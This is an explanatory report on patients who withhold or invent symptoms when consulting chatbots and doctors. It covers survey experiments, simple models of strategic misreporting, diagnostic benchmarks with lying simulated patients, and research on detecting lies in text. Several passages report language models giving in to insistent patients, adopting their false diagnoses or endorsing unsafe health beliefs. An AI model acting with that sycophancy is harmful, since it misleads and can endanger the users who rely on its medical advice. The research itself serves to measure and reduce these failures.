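Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with simulated patients instead of people. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of conversations, but they did poorly on different scenarios than people did. A chatbot that does well with simulated patients can therefore still fail with a person who leaves out important details.

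The experiment is good evidence that people give chatbots incomplete accounts. It had no group that described the scenarios to a doctor, so the Würzburg experiment is the only direct evidence here on whether people would tell a doctor more.

### Less shame, less effort

The older experiments mostly counted admissions. A respondent can admit to having injected drugs with one keystroke, but a symptom report has to be written, and its quality depends on how much effort the writer makes. Few people are ashamed of having flu, so using a chatbot does little to reduce shame. But people may put less effort into describing their symptoms if they doubt that the chatbot will understand them.

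In a trial in rural South Africa, people who answered questions about sex by themselves on a device reported the most stigmatised behaviours more often than those questioned by an interviewer, according to *The impact of self-interviews on response patterns for sensitive topics*. The difference was about 2 percentage points, a relative increase of 45 per cent. The people using the device also left more questions unanswered, by a similar amount. The absence of an interviewer apparently made it easier both to admit to these behaviours and to skip questions.

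The format of the conversation may also matter. Gratch and colleagues and the Würzburg team both changed what people believed about the listener, but Gratch's volunteers felt freer with a machine, while the Würzburg volunteers wrote worse reports for one. Gratch's virtual interviewer asked follow-up questions and reacted to the answers, whereas the Würzburg volunteers wrote a report to be read later. Some of the drop in quality may therefore come from the lack of an interview, and a chatbot that asks good questions could reverse that part.

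This explanation fits the results, but none of these experiments tests it directly. A proper test would have people report an embarrassing complaint and a harmless one to both a supposed chatbot and a supposed doctor, by answering yes-or-no questions and in their own words. If the explanation is right, the chatbot should do best on embarrassing yes-or-no questions and worst on open descriptions of harmless complaints.

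### Promises of privacy

If fear of exposure keeps people from answering honestly, a promise of confidentiality should help. Masters, Keith and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Do privacy assurances work?* with 611 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, who answered eight health questions online on topics such as weight, alcohol, illegal drugs and sex. One group saw only the questions. Other groups also saw a promise of privacy, a statement that accurate answers make a correct diagnosis more likely, or a warning that inaccurate answers make a wrong diagnosis more likely. Two more groups saw the promise and one of the other statements.

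Afterwards the researchers showed people their answers and asked them to rate how much they had overstated or understated each one, on a scale from −5 to 5. The average correction, ignoring direction, was 0.47 with the questions alone, 0.62 with the promise of privacy, and 0.84 with both the promise and the warning. Masters and colleagues conclude that privacy notices make patients less honest, and suggest that clinics present them well in advance of asking for health information.

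The evidence for this is weak. The sentence about a correct diagnosis also produced an average of 0.62, so the effect is not specific to privacy. Nobody weighed the participants, so a larger correction may also mean that the added text made them more willing to own up afterwards, rather than more inclined to lie in the first place.

Masters and colleagues also tracked how people moved the computer mouse, on the theory that a liar starts towards the true answer and then changes course. People who saw added text generally took longer to answer, but they also had more to read. The distance the mouse travelled did not differ clearly across the six groups. The two methods also gave different results for men and women, since men moved the mouse more while women corrected their answers more. A deployer shouldn't remove its privacy notice because of this study, but it shouldn't assume that the notice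 makes users more honest.

### When a false answer pays

The man taking nitrates lies to get sildenafil. Shame and effort explain little of his lie, because ticking a box takes no effort and he has already got over any embarrassment about asking for the drug.

A study from Kenya hints at how a practical benefit can affect people's answers. Van der Elst, Okuku and colleagues (2009), in *Is Audio Computer-Assisted Self-Interview (ACASI) Useful in Risk Behaviour Assessment*, put the same questions to 398 people on the same day, once by computer and once through an interviewer. The participants were joining a cohort for HIV prevention research, which recruited on the basis of sex work, anal sex and sex between men. More men reported injecting drugs on the computer than to the interviewer (10.8 per cent against 2.3), as older research would predict, but fewer reported anal sex (78.0 per cent against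 92.7).

If embarrassment were the only influence, both figures should have been higher on the computer. Some men may have told the interviewer what they thought would qualify them for the cohort. The women's answers fit this explanation too. Of the 95 women who used the computer first, 16 told it that they had not received money for sex, and 15 of those 16 then told the interviewer that they had.

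Participants may instead have been confused, since about two-thirds had never used a computer before. Nearly half the women reported on the computer that they had paid for sex themselves, against 5.8 per cent in the interview, and individual women's two answers hardly matched. It seems more likely that many misunderstood the question than that they were being more candid. The qualifying answers may contain similar mistakes, so van der Elst and colleagues' results are suggestive at best.

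The reasoning behind such answers is simple enough to write down. Suppose B is what a person gains if a false answer succeeds, p is the chance that it will be believed, and C is the expected cost of giving it, including any penalty and any harm to the person's own health. Misreporting then pays when

p × B > C.

Suppose a clinic's intake form asks for a pain score from 0 to 10, and the clinic gives a same-day appointment to anyone who enters 7 or more. If the appointment is worth £25 to every patient and the clinic believes an exaggerated score four times out of five, the expected gain from exaggerating to 7 is 0.8 × £25, or £20. Suppose also that each added point brings the patient unease and risk equivalent to losing £8. Adding two points is worthwhile because the £16 loss is less than the expected gain, but a third point raises the loss to £24. Patients whose true score is 5 or 6 will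 therefore enter 7, and a patient at 4 will tell the truth.

The clinic could respond by raising the threshold to 9. Patients whose true score is 7 or 8 could still reach it by exaggerating, but a patient at 6 would have to add three points and would give up. The clinic would see the right people again, but only because the patients at 7 and 8 lie. An honest patient with a score of 7, who qualified under the old rule, would have to wait.

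In 2016 the computer scientists Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo, Christos Papadimitriou and Mary Wootters analysed this kind of contest in *Strategic Classification*. One player announces a rule for sorting people, who then spend money or effort changing their details to get a better result. The first player does best by allowing for those changes when choosing the rule, as the clinic did when it moved its threshold.

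A threshold on a pain scale can separate patients who need an appointment from those who don't only if exaggerating costs enough. In a chat window, a patient can type a 9 as easily as a 5. If each extra point cost £1 instead of £8, even a patient in no pain could gain more by claiming a 10 than it cost them, so no threshold would separate the two groups.

*Strategic Information Transmission*, a 1982 paper by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, models a person who knows something and tells another, who can't check it but has to act on it. Lying carries no penalty in itself. Crawford and Sobel showed that the listener can still learn something, and learns more when the two sides want more similar outcomes. If they want sufficiently different things, the listener learns nothing. Suppose every patient wants to be seen slightly sooner than the clinic thinks right. Exact pain scores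 stop being believable, because everyone has a reason to add a little. A rough distinction between "urgent" and "can wait" may still be believable, since a person with a mild ache doesn't want to spend the night in an emergency department.

The sildenafil seller and its customer are somewhere in between. The customer wants the drug but doesn't want to collapse, so he has a good reason to mention his nitrates if he believes the warning. His decision depends on how dangerous he thinks the drug is for him. If he once took someone else's sildenafil and felt fine, he may put C close to zero.

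When a rule is fixed and visible, users can easily work out which lie will succeed. If a form asks about nitrates and turns the customer away as soon as he ticks "yes", he learns which answer to change. Someone whose body mass index is just too low for a weight-loss drug can claim to weigh a few kilograms more on the second attempt. A chatbot with no published cut-off reveals less, but a user can tell it several versions of his story and keep the one that works. A pharmacist at a counter would remember that the customer had mentioned nitrates five minutes earlier, but a website's staff will see only his second answer if the site deletes abandoned forms.

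## How a false account changes a model's diagnosis

How much a false account distorts a model's diagnosis depends partly on whether the user hid a fact or invented one. Luo and colleagues measured this difference in the most detail, using simulated consultations published in April 2026. These include the vertigo patient and the man with a dangerous drug reaction described earlier.

### Seventeen kinds of patient

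Luo and colleagues used 85 medical cases. For each, a language model listed 8 to 16 facts that the patient could report, such as when a symptom began or which medicines he took. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, played the patient, and the model under test played the doctor. The doctor could ask questions for up to 20 turns and then had to name a diagnosis.

The patient could be difficult in five ways. He could tell an inconsistent story, misunderstand his illness, speak unclearly, disclose too little, or be impatient and domineering. Each problem came in a moderate and an extreme form, which makes ten kinds of difficult patient. The researchers added one fully cooperative patient and six who each had two extreme problems, for 17 kinds in all. Each of five models interviewed every kind of patient in each of 85 cases, for a total of 7,225 conversations.

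The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses for the cooperative patient, for the extreme forms of fabrication and withholding, and for a patient who did both.

| Model | Cooperative | Fabricating | Withholding | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.6 | 60.0 | 76.5 | 52.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.4 | 63.5 | 74.1 | 47.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6 | 55.3 | 68.2 | 29.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.1 | 54.1 | 62.4 | 38.8 |
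| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 69.4 | 49.4 | 63.5 | 32.9 |
| Average | 78.8 | 56.5 | 68.9 | 40.2 |

Fabrication lowered the models' scores by an average of 22.4 points, and withholding lowered them by 9.9. The drop from fabrication is unlikely to be due to chance in any of the five models. The drop from withholding was statistically clear only in DeepSeek and Gemini, but 85 cases are too few to reliably detect a difference of 6 to 9 points, so the other three models may well be vulnerable to withholding too.

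Gemini was the best at diagnosing cooperative patients, with an 8-point lead, but it lost the most points when patients fabricated and fell behind GPT-5.4. The models lost 3.1 points when a patient only contradicted himself now and then, about a seventh of what they lost when a patient kept up a false story.

The models obtained about 76 per cent of the listed facts from a cooperative patient. That share fell by only 6 points when the patient fabricated and 8 when he withheld information. Fabrication did more than twice as much damage as withholding, even though the models learned slightly more of the truth when the patient fabricated, so the false statements themselves probably account for most of the extra damage.

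The figure for withholding is low partly because these patients eventually disclosed what they were hiding. In Luo and colleagues' withholding script, the patient reveals a hidden fact once the doctor asks about it directly, explains why it is relevant and reassures him. The man who wants sildenafil has a reason to keep hiding the fact. A loss of 9.9 points is a fair estimate for reluctant patients, but probably too low for those determined not to tell.

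Leaving out the 22 cases that no model solved with a cooperative patient could have inflated the scores in the first column. The effect is probably small, because the average score with incoherent patients, which had no such advantage, was 81.2 per cent.

These losses apply only to conversations with difficult patients. If one patient in 20 fabricated on this scale, a model's overall accuracy would fall by only about 1.1 points (0.05 × 22.4). A clinic that tracked only overall accuracy could easily miss the problem.

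### When a patient does both

When patients fabricated and withheld in the same conversation, the models got 40.2 per cent of cases right. Luo and colleagues compared this with the accuracy one would expect if the two behaviours did their damage independently. They divided observed accuracy by expected accuracy, which comes to

O/E = (accuracy with both × accuracy with neither) / (accuracy with fabrication × accuracy with withholding).

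Fabrication alone leaves the models with 56.5/78.8 of their normal accuracy, or 72 per cent. Withholding alone leaves 68.9/78.8, or 87 per cent. If the effects were independent, a patient who did both would leave 87 per cent of that 72 per cent, which is 63 per cent of normal, and the models would get 49.4 per cent of cases right. They did worse:

(40.2 × 78.8) / (56.5 × 68.9) = 0.81.

A ratio of 1 would mean that the combination did as much damage as expected from the separate effects. A ratio below 1 means that it did more, in this case about nine extra wrong diagnoses per hundred conversations. The conclusion also holds if the effects are added instead of multiplied, since the two separate losses add up to 32.3 points and the actual drop was 38.6.

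The other two pairs that included fabrication were also below 1, at 0.70 when the patient was also incoherent and 0.78 when he was in denial. The three pairs without fabrication ranged from 0.97 to 1.09. Luo and colleagues also looked at cases that a model had solved with a cooperative patient and with each of the two behaviours on its own. When the behaviours were combined, the model got 35 to 44 per cent of these cases wrong if one of the two was fabrication, and 11 to 16 per cent if neither was.

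The interaction does not appear in every model. The scores in the table give a ratio for fabrication with withholding of 0.61 for Claude but 1.04 for Gemini, which means no interaction for Gemini. With 85 cases per score, each model's ratio is rough, so the average across models is more reliable than the ranking.

### The vertigo patient and the drug reaction

The vertigo case shows how fabricating and withholding interact in one patient. All five models diagnosed him correctly when he only fabricated information or only withheld it. When he did both, four of the five instead diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply that can be a warning sign of a stroke.

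His script hid 9 of his 15 facts at first. Two of those facts, the three-minute duration and the head-movement trigger, point strongly to the harmless diagnosis. When he only fabricated, his answers to the models' questions revealed both facts and corrected his claim of 10 to 15 minutes, but when he also withheld information, the claim went uncorrected.

The exception, Qwen 3.5 Plus, asked whether the spell began right after he changed position, for example by rolling over in bed, and so learned about the trigger. It then carried out a head-movement test that reproduced the vertigo. The benchmark includes no physical examinations, so the result must have come from the model playing the patient.

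Luo and colleagues describe this man's fabrications inconsistently. In the main text, he reports slurred speech and blurred vision, which are typical signs of a stroke. In the appendix, he only contradicts himself about details such as the vomiting and how long the spell lasted. If the first description is right, the four models responded sensibly to alarming symptoms that happened to be false. If the second is right, they suspected a stroke based on little more than an exaggerated duration. The case illustrates well how the two behaviours can combine, but it can't show which falsehood caused the error.

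The patient with the drug reaction had neuroleptic malignant syndrome, which causes fever, rigid muscles and confusion. In the version where he was in denial and made up symptoms, his invented headache and sore neck led four of the five models to diagnose meningitis. Claude diagnosed him correctly after asking about his medicines and learning that he took haloperidol, an antipsychotic. Gemini and GPT-5.4 did not ask what medicines he took.

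Luo and colleagues conclude that better questioning helps against withholding but not against fabrication. They think only outside evidence, such as test results or medical records, can correct fabrication. The drug-reaction case suggests that this is too strong, since one routine question revealed a true fact that outweighed the invented ones. In the overall scores, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek, which asked the most questions, lost about 19 and 20 points to fabrication, while Claude and Gemini, which asked roughly half as many, lost 22 and 31. Four models are too few to prove much, but the pattern is compatible with questioning helping somewhat against both withholding and fabrication. The scores don't measure whether a model pointed out a contradiction to the patient.

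### Missing evidence and false evidence

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how two falsehoods can together change a diagnosis that neither would change alone. Suppose a doctor is choosing between harmless vertigo and a transient ischaemic attack, and the patient's age and general symptoms favour vertigo by 2 to 1. The head-movement trigger, if the doctor learns of it, favours vertigo by a further 20 to 1. Slurred speech, if the patient reports it, favours the attack by 10 to 1. When pieces of evidence are independent, the odds multiply.

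With an honest patient, the odds are 2 × 20, or 40 to 1 for vertigo. If he hides the trigger, they are 2 to 1. If he reveals the trigger but invents slurred speech, they are 40/10, or 4 to 1. Vertigo is the better diagnosis in all three cases. If he hides the trigger and invents the slurred speech, the odds are 2/10, or 5 to 1 in favour of the attack. The doctor reasons correctly every time, but she gets the last case wrong because both falsehoods together lower the odds of vertigo enough to change the diagnosis, which neither does alone.

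The same arithmetic suggests why pairs without fabrication showed no extra damage. Hiding facts removes evidence for the right diagnosis but adds none for a particular wrong one. A doctor left with odds of 2 to 1 knows she is unsure and has a reason to keep asking questions, and developers can train a model to do the same. If an invented symptom moves the odds to 5 to 1 for the wrong disease, she has less reason to continue because she already has an explanation that fits.

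A model can still make a confident mistake when a patient leaves out facts and a common condition explains the rest. One of Luo and colleagues' patients had haemophilia, an inherited clotting disorder, and hid his bruises, swollen joints and family history. The models diagnosed simple bleeding after a tooth extraction, which was reasonable given what he had told them.

More recent models' diagnoses also depend on how much the patient tells them. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) describes two consultations that Claude Opus 5.5 held about the same case, a 30-year-old whose back hurt after he moved something heavy. One simulated user mostly reported pain and stiffness, and the model suggested a strained muscle or ligament. The other also volunteered examination findings, blood tests and a scan of the spine, and the model then considered joint injury and inflammation. The first consultation scored 55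 for how well it covered the case, and the second scored 90. This is only one case, and the score doesn't measure whether the diagnosis was right.

Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, tested the effect of false evidence without an interview. They gave nine models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.6, the facts of published case reports one at a time. After each fact, the model could wait for more or choose among ten diagnoses. They added a misleading finding to 318 cases, in either a weak or a strong version. The strong version lowered accuracy by up to 26.7 points more than the weak one.

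The researchers also measured the probability that each model gave to every diagnosis. A false finding raised the probability of the wrong diagnosis, and some of that increase remained even after the model had all the true facts. A misleading finding also had an effect when it came after the true facts were enough to settle the case. Responding to a late finding may be reasonable, since a good doctor would also think again if a patient suddenly mentioned a new symptom. But drawing out every true fact would not fully protect a model from being misled by an invented one.

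### Poor communication without invented facts

In *VeriSim*, Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues (2026) tried to stop simulated patients from making anything up. A checking program compared each statement with the patient's medical record and sent it back for rewriting if the record did not support it. The patients could still be forgetful, anxious, long-winded, secretive, medically uninformed or attached to a diagnosis from the internet, and each had two of these problems. Across 300 cases, the accuracy of seven models fell by 15 to 25 points and conversations became 34 to 55 per cent longer.

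These losses are about as large as the loss from fabrication in Luo and colleagues' experiment, where vague or incoherent speech did no harm. The results probably differ partly because Mansouri and colleagues tested older open-weight models (ones whose files anyone can download), the smallest of which lost the most. The length of the answers probably also matters. Mansouri's patients had to stay under 50 words, so digressions took the place of useful facts, while Luo's incoherent patients talked at length and revealed slightly more facts than cooperative ones.

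*VeriSim* also doesn't clearly separate poor communication from falsified input. A very anxious patient exaggerates all his symptoms, and a secretive one denies drinking until the doctor coaxes it out of him. The checker allows such denials if they fit the patient's assigned problem. The 15 to 25 points therefore reflect a mixture of honest confusion, exaggeration and withholding, and can't be compared directly with Luo's 9.9 for withholding.

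Mansouri and colleagues found that irrelevant remarks misled the model in 43.6 per cent of the failures. A patient with pneumonia might ramble about a family trip, for example, and the model would pursue infections that travellers catch. In another 38.2 per cent, the model did not clarify an everyday phrase such as "sugar problems". In the remaining 18.2 per cent, it settled on a diagnosis too early, particularly with patients who withheld symptoms. The remark about the trip was true, but it worked much like an invented symptom because it supported a coherent but wrong explanation. Fabrication reliably provides such support, but a patient can also provide it by accident.

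### Insisting on a diagnosis

A patient can also mislead a model without misstating any symptoms. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, used 1,273 questions modelled on the American medical licensing exam, each with four answers. Their simulated patient kept all the facts of the case but believed a plausible wrong answer and stressed whatever seemed to support it. A real patient who does this may be honestly mistaken, or may be faking the belief to get a drug he wants.

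Six models from 2023 and 2024 were between 7 and 39 percentage points less accurate when the patient believed a wrong diagnosis than when he had no theory. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell the most, from 64.0 to 25.0 per cent, which is no better than guessing. Between 47 and 81 per cent of the models' wrong answers matched the patient's belief, compared with the third expected if errors were random.

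Extra instructions helped little. When Zuo and colleagues told the models to separate objective facts from the patient's opinions before deciding, four of the six did worse. They got better results by giving the finished conversation to a second model, o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering. With the insistent patient, this raised accuracy by 10 to 39 points for five of the six models.

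Part of that gain came from o1-mini's greater skill, since accuracy with the neutral patient rose as well. Even when o1-mini made the diagnosis, accuracy was 5.5 to 14.8 points lower with the insistent patient than with the neutral one. When o1-mini also conducted the interview, the gap was only 2.1 points. Some of the loss therefore seems to happen during the interview, when a weaker model follows the patient's theory and leaves a slanted record for the model making the diagnosis.

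Newer models resist better, though not completely. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026), a simulated patient repeated a false belief about his diagnosis over three turns without adding any medical facts. Across nine models and 1,391 cases, the model adopted the belief in 23.2 per cent of conversations. When the belief was a close alternative to the right diagnosis, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7 per cent and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7 per cent.

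The researchers also invented diseases for the patient to believe in. Sonnet never accepted one and Luna accepted them in 2.8 per cent of conversations, but Gemma-3-27B, an older open-weight model, did so half the time. Despite its low acceptance rates, Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5 per cent of conversations with the close alternatives, usually to something that neither it nor the patient had put first. Some of those changes may have been improvements, because many of the cases were hard and models often get them wrong at first.

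Manoranjan and colleagues also tested a patient who voiced mild doubt without naming a disease. The models changed their leading diagnosis more often for him than for most of the patients who argued for a particular diagnosis. Disagreement seems to affect the models' diagnoses regardless of its content.

### Pressure for a drug or a scan

*SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models give in to a patient's request. The researchers gave 19 models explicit medical guidelines and a simulated patient who demanded something the guidelines advise against: opioids for back pain, antibiotics for a viral sinus infection or a CT scan for a low-risk headache. The patient kept asking for ten rounds.

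Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3-mini refused in all 75 of their conversations, and Mistral Medium 3.1 gave in every time. GPT-5 refused all requests for opioids and antibiotics but agreed to the scan in 52 per cent of cases. The patient's tactics made little difference to his success rate, which was 35 to 39 per cent whether he pleaded fear, told anecdotes, cited studies, challenged the doctor or acted as though the matter was already decided.

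The patients reported their symptoms truthfully, so the experiment tests whether a model resists pressure, not how it handles lies. A model that never yields to pressure may still be easy to deceive. The man with sinusitis had been ill for eight days, and one of the guideline's grounds for antibiotics is an illness of ten days or more. If he had claimed ten days instead of pleading, a model that followed the guideline would have had a reason to prescribe them. Peng and colleagues did not test this.

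Joy and Farhan (2026), in *MedPRESS*, come closer to testing falsified input. They wrote 600 conversations in which a user holds an unsafe belief about medicines, self-care or symptoms and defends it over five messages. At the first message, 20 models agreed with the belief in 5.9 per cent of replies. Agreement rose to 58.5 per cent at the second message, in which the user cited personal experience, and to 75.7 per cent by the fifth. GPT-5.4-Mini agreed least often, in 21.9 per cent of replies across all five messages, but even it agreed at least once in half of its conversations.

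A user can easily make up a claim to have done something before without harm, and that claim alone might move a model from safe to unsafe advice. The experiment can't quite establish this, because personal experience always came second in the script. Any first objection might have had a similar effect, as the mildly doubtful patient in Manoranjan and colleagues' study suggests. The scoring was also strict, since a reply that warned the user but still supported the belief counted as unsafe. Joy and Farhan left out most of the leading commercial models because of cost and limited access, so the average is weak evidence about the best available systems.

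### How realistic the lying patients are

In most of these experiments a language model played the patient, and there is good evidence that models play patients badly. *The Average Patient* (2026) compares 17 models with real respondents on psychiatric questionnaires. Among people with the same total score, answers varied 1.5 to 11 times as much as the models' answers. One depressed person might sleep badly and another might feel worthless, but the models tended to report nearly every symptom at a moderate level.

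The study also compares how people and models lie. In an earlier experiment, 39 uninjured students filled in a questionnaire about post-traumatic symptoms as though they were injured, on the understanding that this would lower their tuition. The students did not raise their totals, and they answered "not at all" almost as often as genuine patients with the same totals. When the models switched from playing a genuine patient to playing a pretender, 15 of the 17 raised their totals and chose "extremely" more often. The human group was small, but the difference suggests that simulated liars exaggerate more crudely than real ones. A model that copes well with simulated liars could therefore still fail with a person who lies more moderately.

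The finding applies only partly to Luo and colleagues' simulated patients, which were based on a list of specific facts rather than a label such as "severely depressed". In *The Average Patient*, giving a model a real person's symptoms restored half to two thirds of the missing variety. But Claude Opus 4.5 played the patient in all 7,225 of Luo's conversations, so any quirk in how it lies affects every result.

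Simulated patients also depart from their scripts. Without the checking program, Mansouri and colleagues' patients invented symptoms in 24.2 per cent of their responses. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) lists unprompted oversharing as another fault. Both faults would make difficult patients look less harmful than they are. Accidental inventions lower the score for supposedly honest patients, which narrows the gap between them and the difficult ones, and patients who are meant to withhold information volunteer it instead. Luo's experiment offers some reassurance, because a language model reviewed 100 of the conversations and found no difficult behaviour that the researchers had not asked for.

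The 22.4-point figure for the fabrication scripts, by contrast, is probably too high for ordinary lies. A language model wrote the scripts with access to the case details, and some of the stories clearly suggest one wrong disease. Few patients know which symptoms would make a drug reaction look like meningitis, and fewer would want to fake them. Someone who invents a symptom to get a sick note will usually tell a less coherent story. The figure may be about right for a person who first asks a chatbot which symptoms to report.

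## Why lies are hard to detect from text

A model that could recognise an invented symptom could leave it out of the diagnosis. For decades, psychologists have looked for reliable signs of lying, and computer scientists have since trained programs to find them in written text. Both groups have made some progress, but neither people nor programs detect lies well enough for a clinic or an online pharmacy to act on their judgements.

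### How well people do

*Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to distinguish lies from truths without training or special aids. They were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. They correctly classified 61 per cent of the truths but only 47 per cent of the lies.

Researchers call this tendency to believe people truth bias. It looks like a weakness partly because these experiments usually contain as many lies as truths, a convention that Levine and Serota (2025) re-examine in *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research*. If only 5 statements in 100 were lies, the same judges would get about 60 per cent right (0.05 × 47 + 0.95 × 61). Believing every statement would give 95 per cent accuracy without detecting a single lie, so overall accuracy is a poor guide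 to how useful a lie detector is.

People might be bad at detecting lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because good signs hardly exist. Hartwig and Bond (2011) tested both explanations in *Why do lie-catchers fail?* and found that people strongly associate lying with an impression of incompetence (a correlation of 0.59), so a patient who rambles and can't find the right word may look dishonest. People everywhere also believe that liars avoid eye contact, according to Levine (2018).

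Reliable signs of lying are scarce. In *Cues to deception*, DePaulo, Malone and colleagues (2003) combined 1,338 estimates of 158 possible signs. On average, liars were tenser and less forthcoming, and told less compelling stories, with fewer ordinary imperfections and unusual details. But many of the signs had little or no link to lying. The signs were stronger when people were motivated to succeed, especially when their identity was at stake rather than money or another material gain. The man who wants sildenafil has a material motive, so his lie may be among the harder ones to spot.

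In *Lessons From Pinocchio*, Luke used simulations to show that small studies and the selective publication of positive results may have greatly inflated many estimates of how strong the signs of lying are, even though those estimates are already low.

A short calculation shows how little a weak sign is worth. Suppose liars give fewer details that someone else could check, and the averages for liars and honest people differ by g times the typical spread between individuals. If the two groups are equally large and both follow a bell curve of the same width, the best rule is to draw a line midway between the averages and call everyone on one side a liar. The share of correct verdicts is then

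accuracy = Φ(g/2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, use this formula to compare earlier reviews. For single signs that a program measures by counting categories of words, g was 0.26, which gives an accuracy of 55.2 per cent. For checkable details it was 0.49, which gives 59.7 per cent. To get 95 per cent of verdicts right, a single sign would need a g of about 3.3.

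Combining signs of lying improves detection up to a point. Loconte and colleagues cite an estimate that a good combination could in theory reach about 68 per cent accuracy. Trained coders who scored statements against a checklist were about 70 per cent accurate. Accuracy was 71 per cent with interviews that made lying more mentally demanding, compared with 56 per cent with standard interviews.

### Whether clinicians do better

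Experience seems to help people little in detecting lies. *Experts’ Failure to Consider the Negative Predictive Power of Symptom Validity Tests* (Niesten, Merckelbach and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which six actors went to a treatment centre and pretended to have post-traumatic stress disorder. At first the clinicians did not notice. Once they knew that some patients were pretending, they correctly identified 50 per cent of the actors but also misjudged 57 per cent of the genuine patients. Six actors are too few for precise rates, but the warning apparently made the clinicians suspicious without helping them tell actors from patients.

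Researchers who study the quality of care often send actors to clinics unannounced to pose as patients, and few doctors notice. The review *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* cites three reports in which clinicians recognised about 3 per cent of the actors. In *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine*, ten college students with a week's training consulted doctors on Chinese online platforms in 2022. They pretended to have hives or a child with diarrhoea, and no doctor voiced suspicion.

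The actors had rehearsed a medically coherent script, and nearly everyone who complains of hives really has them, so a doctor who suspected every such patient would almost always be wrong. The results therefore don't show that doctors are careless. Some doctors may also have had doubts they kept to themselves. But an online consultation is close to a chatbot's situation, and a coherent false story evidently goes unchallenged there.

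### How a program learns to spot lies

Eye contact and a nervous manner are weak signs of lying at best, so a program that works only on text loses little by not seeing them.

To build a detector, researchers collect statements labelled as true or false and turn each one into numbers, for instance by counting how often each word occurs. A program then finds the weights for these numbers that best separate the two groups. If the false hotel reviews in the collection use "luxury" more often than the genuine ones, the word might count two points towards a lie, and "bathroom" one point towards the truth. The program adds up the points to classify a new review. More advanced programs also represent a word's meaning and context, but they too learn whatever distinguishes the two groups.

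The differences a program finds between true and false texts may have little to do with lying. In the most widely reused collection, the genuine hotel reviews come from TripAdvisor, while paid workers on Mechanical Turk wrote the false ones. A program can therefore score well by distinguishing travellers from paid writers. About a quarter of the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed used this collection.

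A review of 25 years of research pooled the results of 3,653 programs for detecting lies in text. Their average accuracy, adjusted to an equal mix of lies and truths, was 74.4 per cent. More advanced methods raised it only slightly. Language models with additional training on labelled lies did 3.5 percentage points better than simple statistical programs, but large models, which researchers mostly instructed rather than trained further, did 1.2 points worse.

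The labels that mark statements as true or false are often doubtful. Researchers could check each statement in only 12 per cent of the reports, for instance because participants had described an object or taken part in a staged crime. In 38 per cent, researchers told participants to lie or be honest and trusted them to comply, although the lies may draw on real experiences and the honest accounts may contain false details. In another 26 per cent, researchers inferred the labels, for example from court decisions or readers' impressions. A program trained on readers' impressions can at best learn what people find suspicious, which is a poor guide to what is false.

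A fairer test is to train a program on one collection of texts and try it on another. Researchers tested 24 per cent of the programs this way, which lowered accuracy by 4.7 points on average. The loss can be much larger when the subject changes. Loconte and colleagues cite research in which programs that recognised false opinions did no better than chance on false statements about people's plans. *UNIDECOR* (2023), a comparison of publicly available collections, also found that detectors transferred poorly, particularly between subjects.

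About 42 per cent of the reports relied on fake reviews, and 64 per cent dealt with fabrication. Patients often withhold facts instead, so the 74 per cent figure is probably too optimistic for them, which is a serious problem for medical use.

### Language models as judges

A language model can judge a statement's honesty without special training. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, tested whether giving models psychologists' writing about lying helps. They took 700 statements from five collections, including hotel reviews, court testimony and interviews in which students denied cheating in a trivia game. Four models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash) judged every statement twice under each of seven theories of deception, once with only a description of the theory and once with extracts from its literature as well, for a total of 39,200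 judgements.

Without the extracts, the models correctly classified 62.1 per cent of the truths and 43.8 per cent of the lies, almost the same rates as for the people in Bond and DePaulo's review. With the extracts, they correctly classified slightly more lies (47.0 per cent) but slightly fewer truths (59.7 per cent), so overall accuracy did not improve. But their verdicts depended heavily on which theory they received. The table shows the results for four of the seven theories, with and without extracts combined.

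| Theory | Lies caught (%) | Truths passed (%) | Average of the two (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-default theory: most people are honest, and others believe them by default | 12.8 | 88.7 | 50.8 |
| Information manipulation theory: liars distort information or leave it out | 31.0 | 67.6 | 49.3 |
| Details and complications: honest accounts contain more of both | 64.6 | 54.8 | 59.7 |
| Verifiability approach: liars avoid details that others could check | 78.3 | 39.4 | 58.9 |

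The last column shows the accuracy the models would have had with equal numbers of lies and truths. With truth-default theory, the models were 57.9 per cent accurate overall, but only because the collection contained more truths than lies. On an equal mix, they would have done barely better than chance. With the verifiability approach, they caught six times as many lies but also labelled about three-fifths of the honest statements as lies.

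The two theories about details gave the models a modest advantage over chance. But Markowitz and Levine conclude that, for the most part, a theory changed how readily a model called something a lie and did little to help it tell lies from truths. A deployer could cause the same shift by accident by telling a chatbot to watch for patients who exaggerate. The chatbot would probably catch more of them, but it would also suspect more honest patients.

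Language models detect lies much more accurately in some collections of text than in others. Markowitz and Levine cite an earlier study in which language models reached nearly 80 per cent accuracy on court testimony but did only slightly better than chance on hotel reviews. The labels for the testimony came from the evidence and the verdicts, so the models may partly have predicted which speakers a court would disbelieve.

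Lies are harder to detect when they don't conflict with known facts. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) asked people in Germany and Britain to argue for claims they believed and claims they didn't, and promised a bonus for convincing arguments. Two participants wrote, correctly, that a camel's hump holds fat. One was honest, but the other was lying, because they believed humps hold water.

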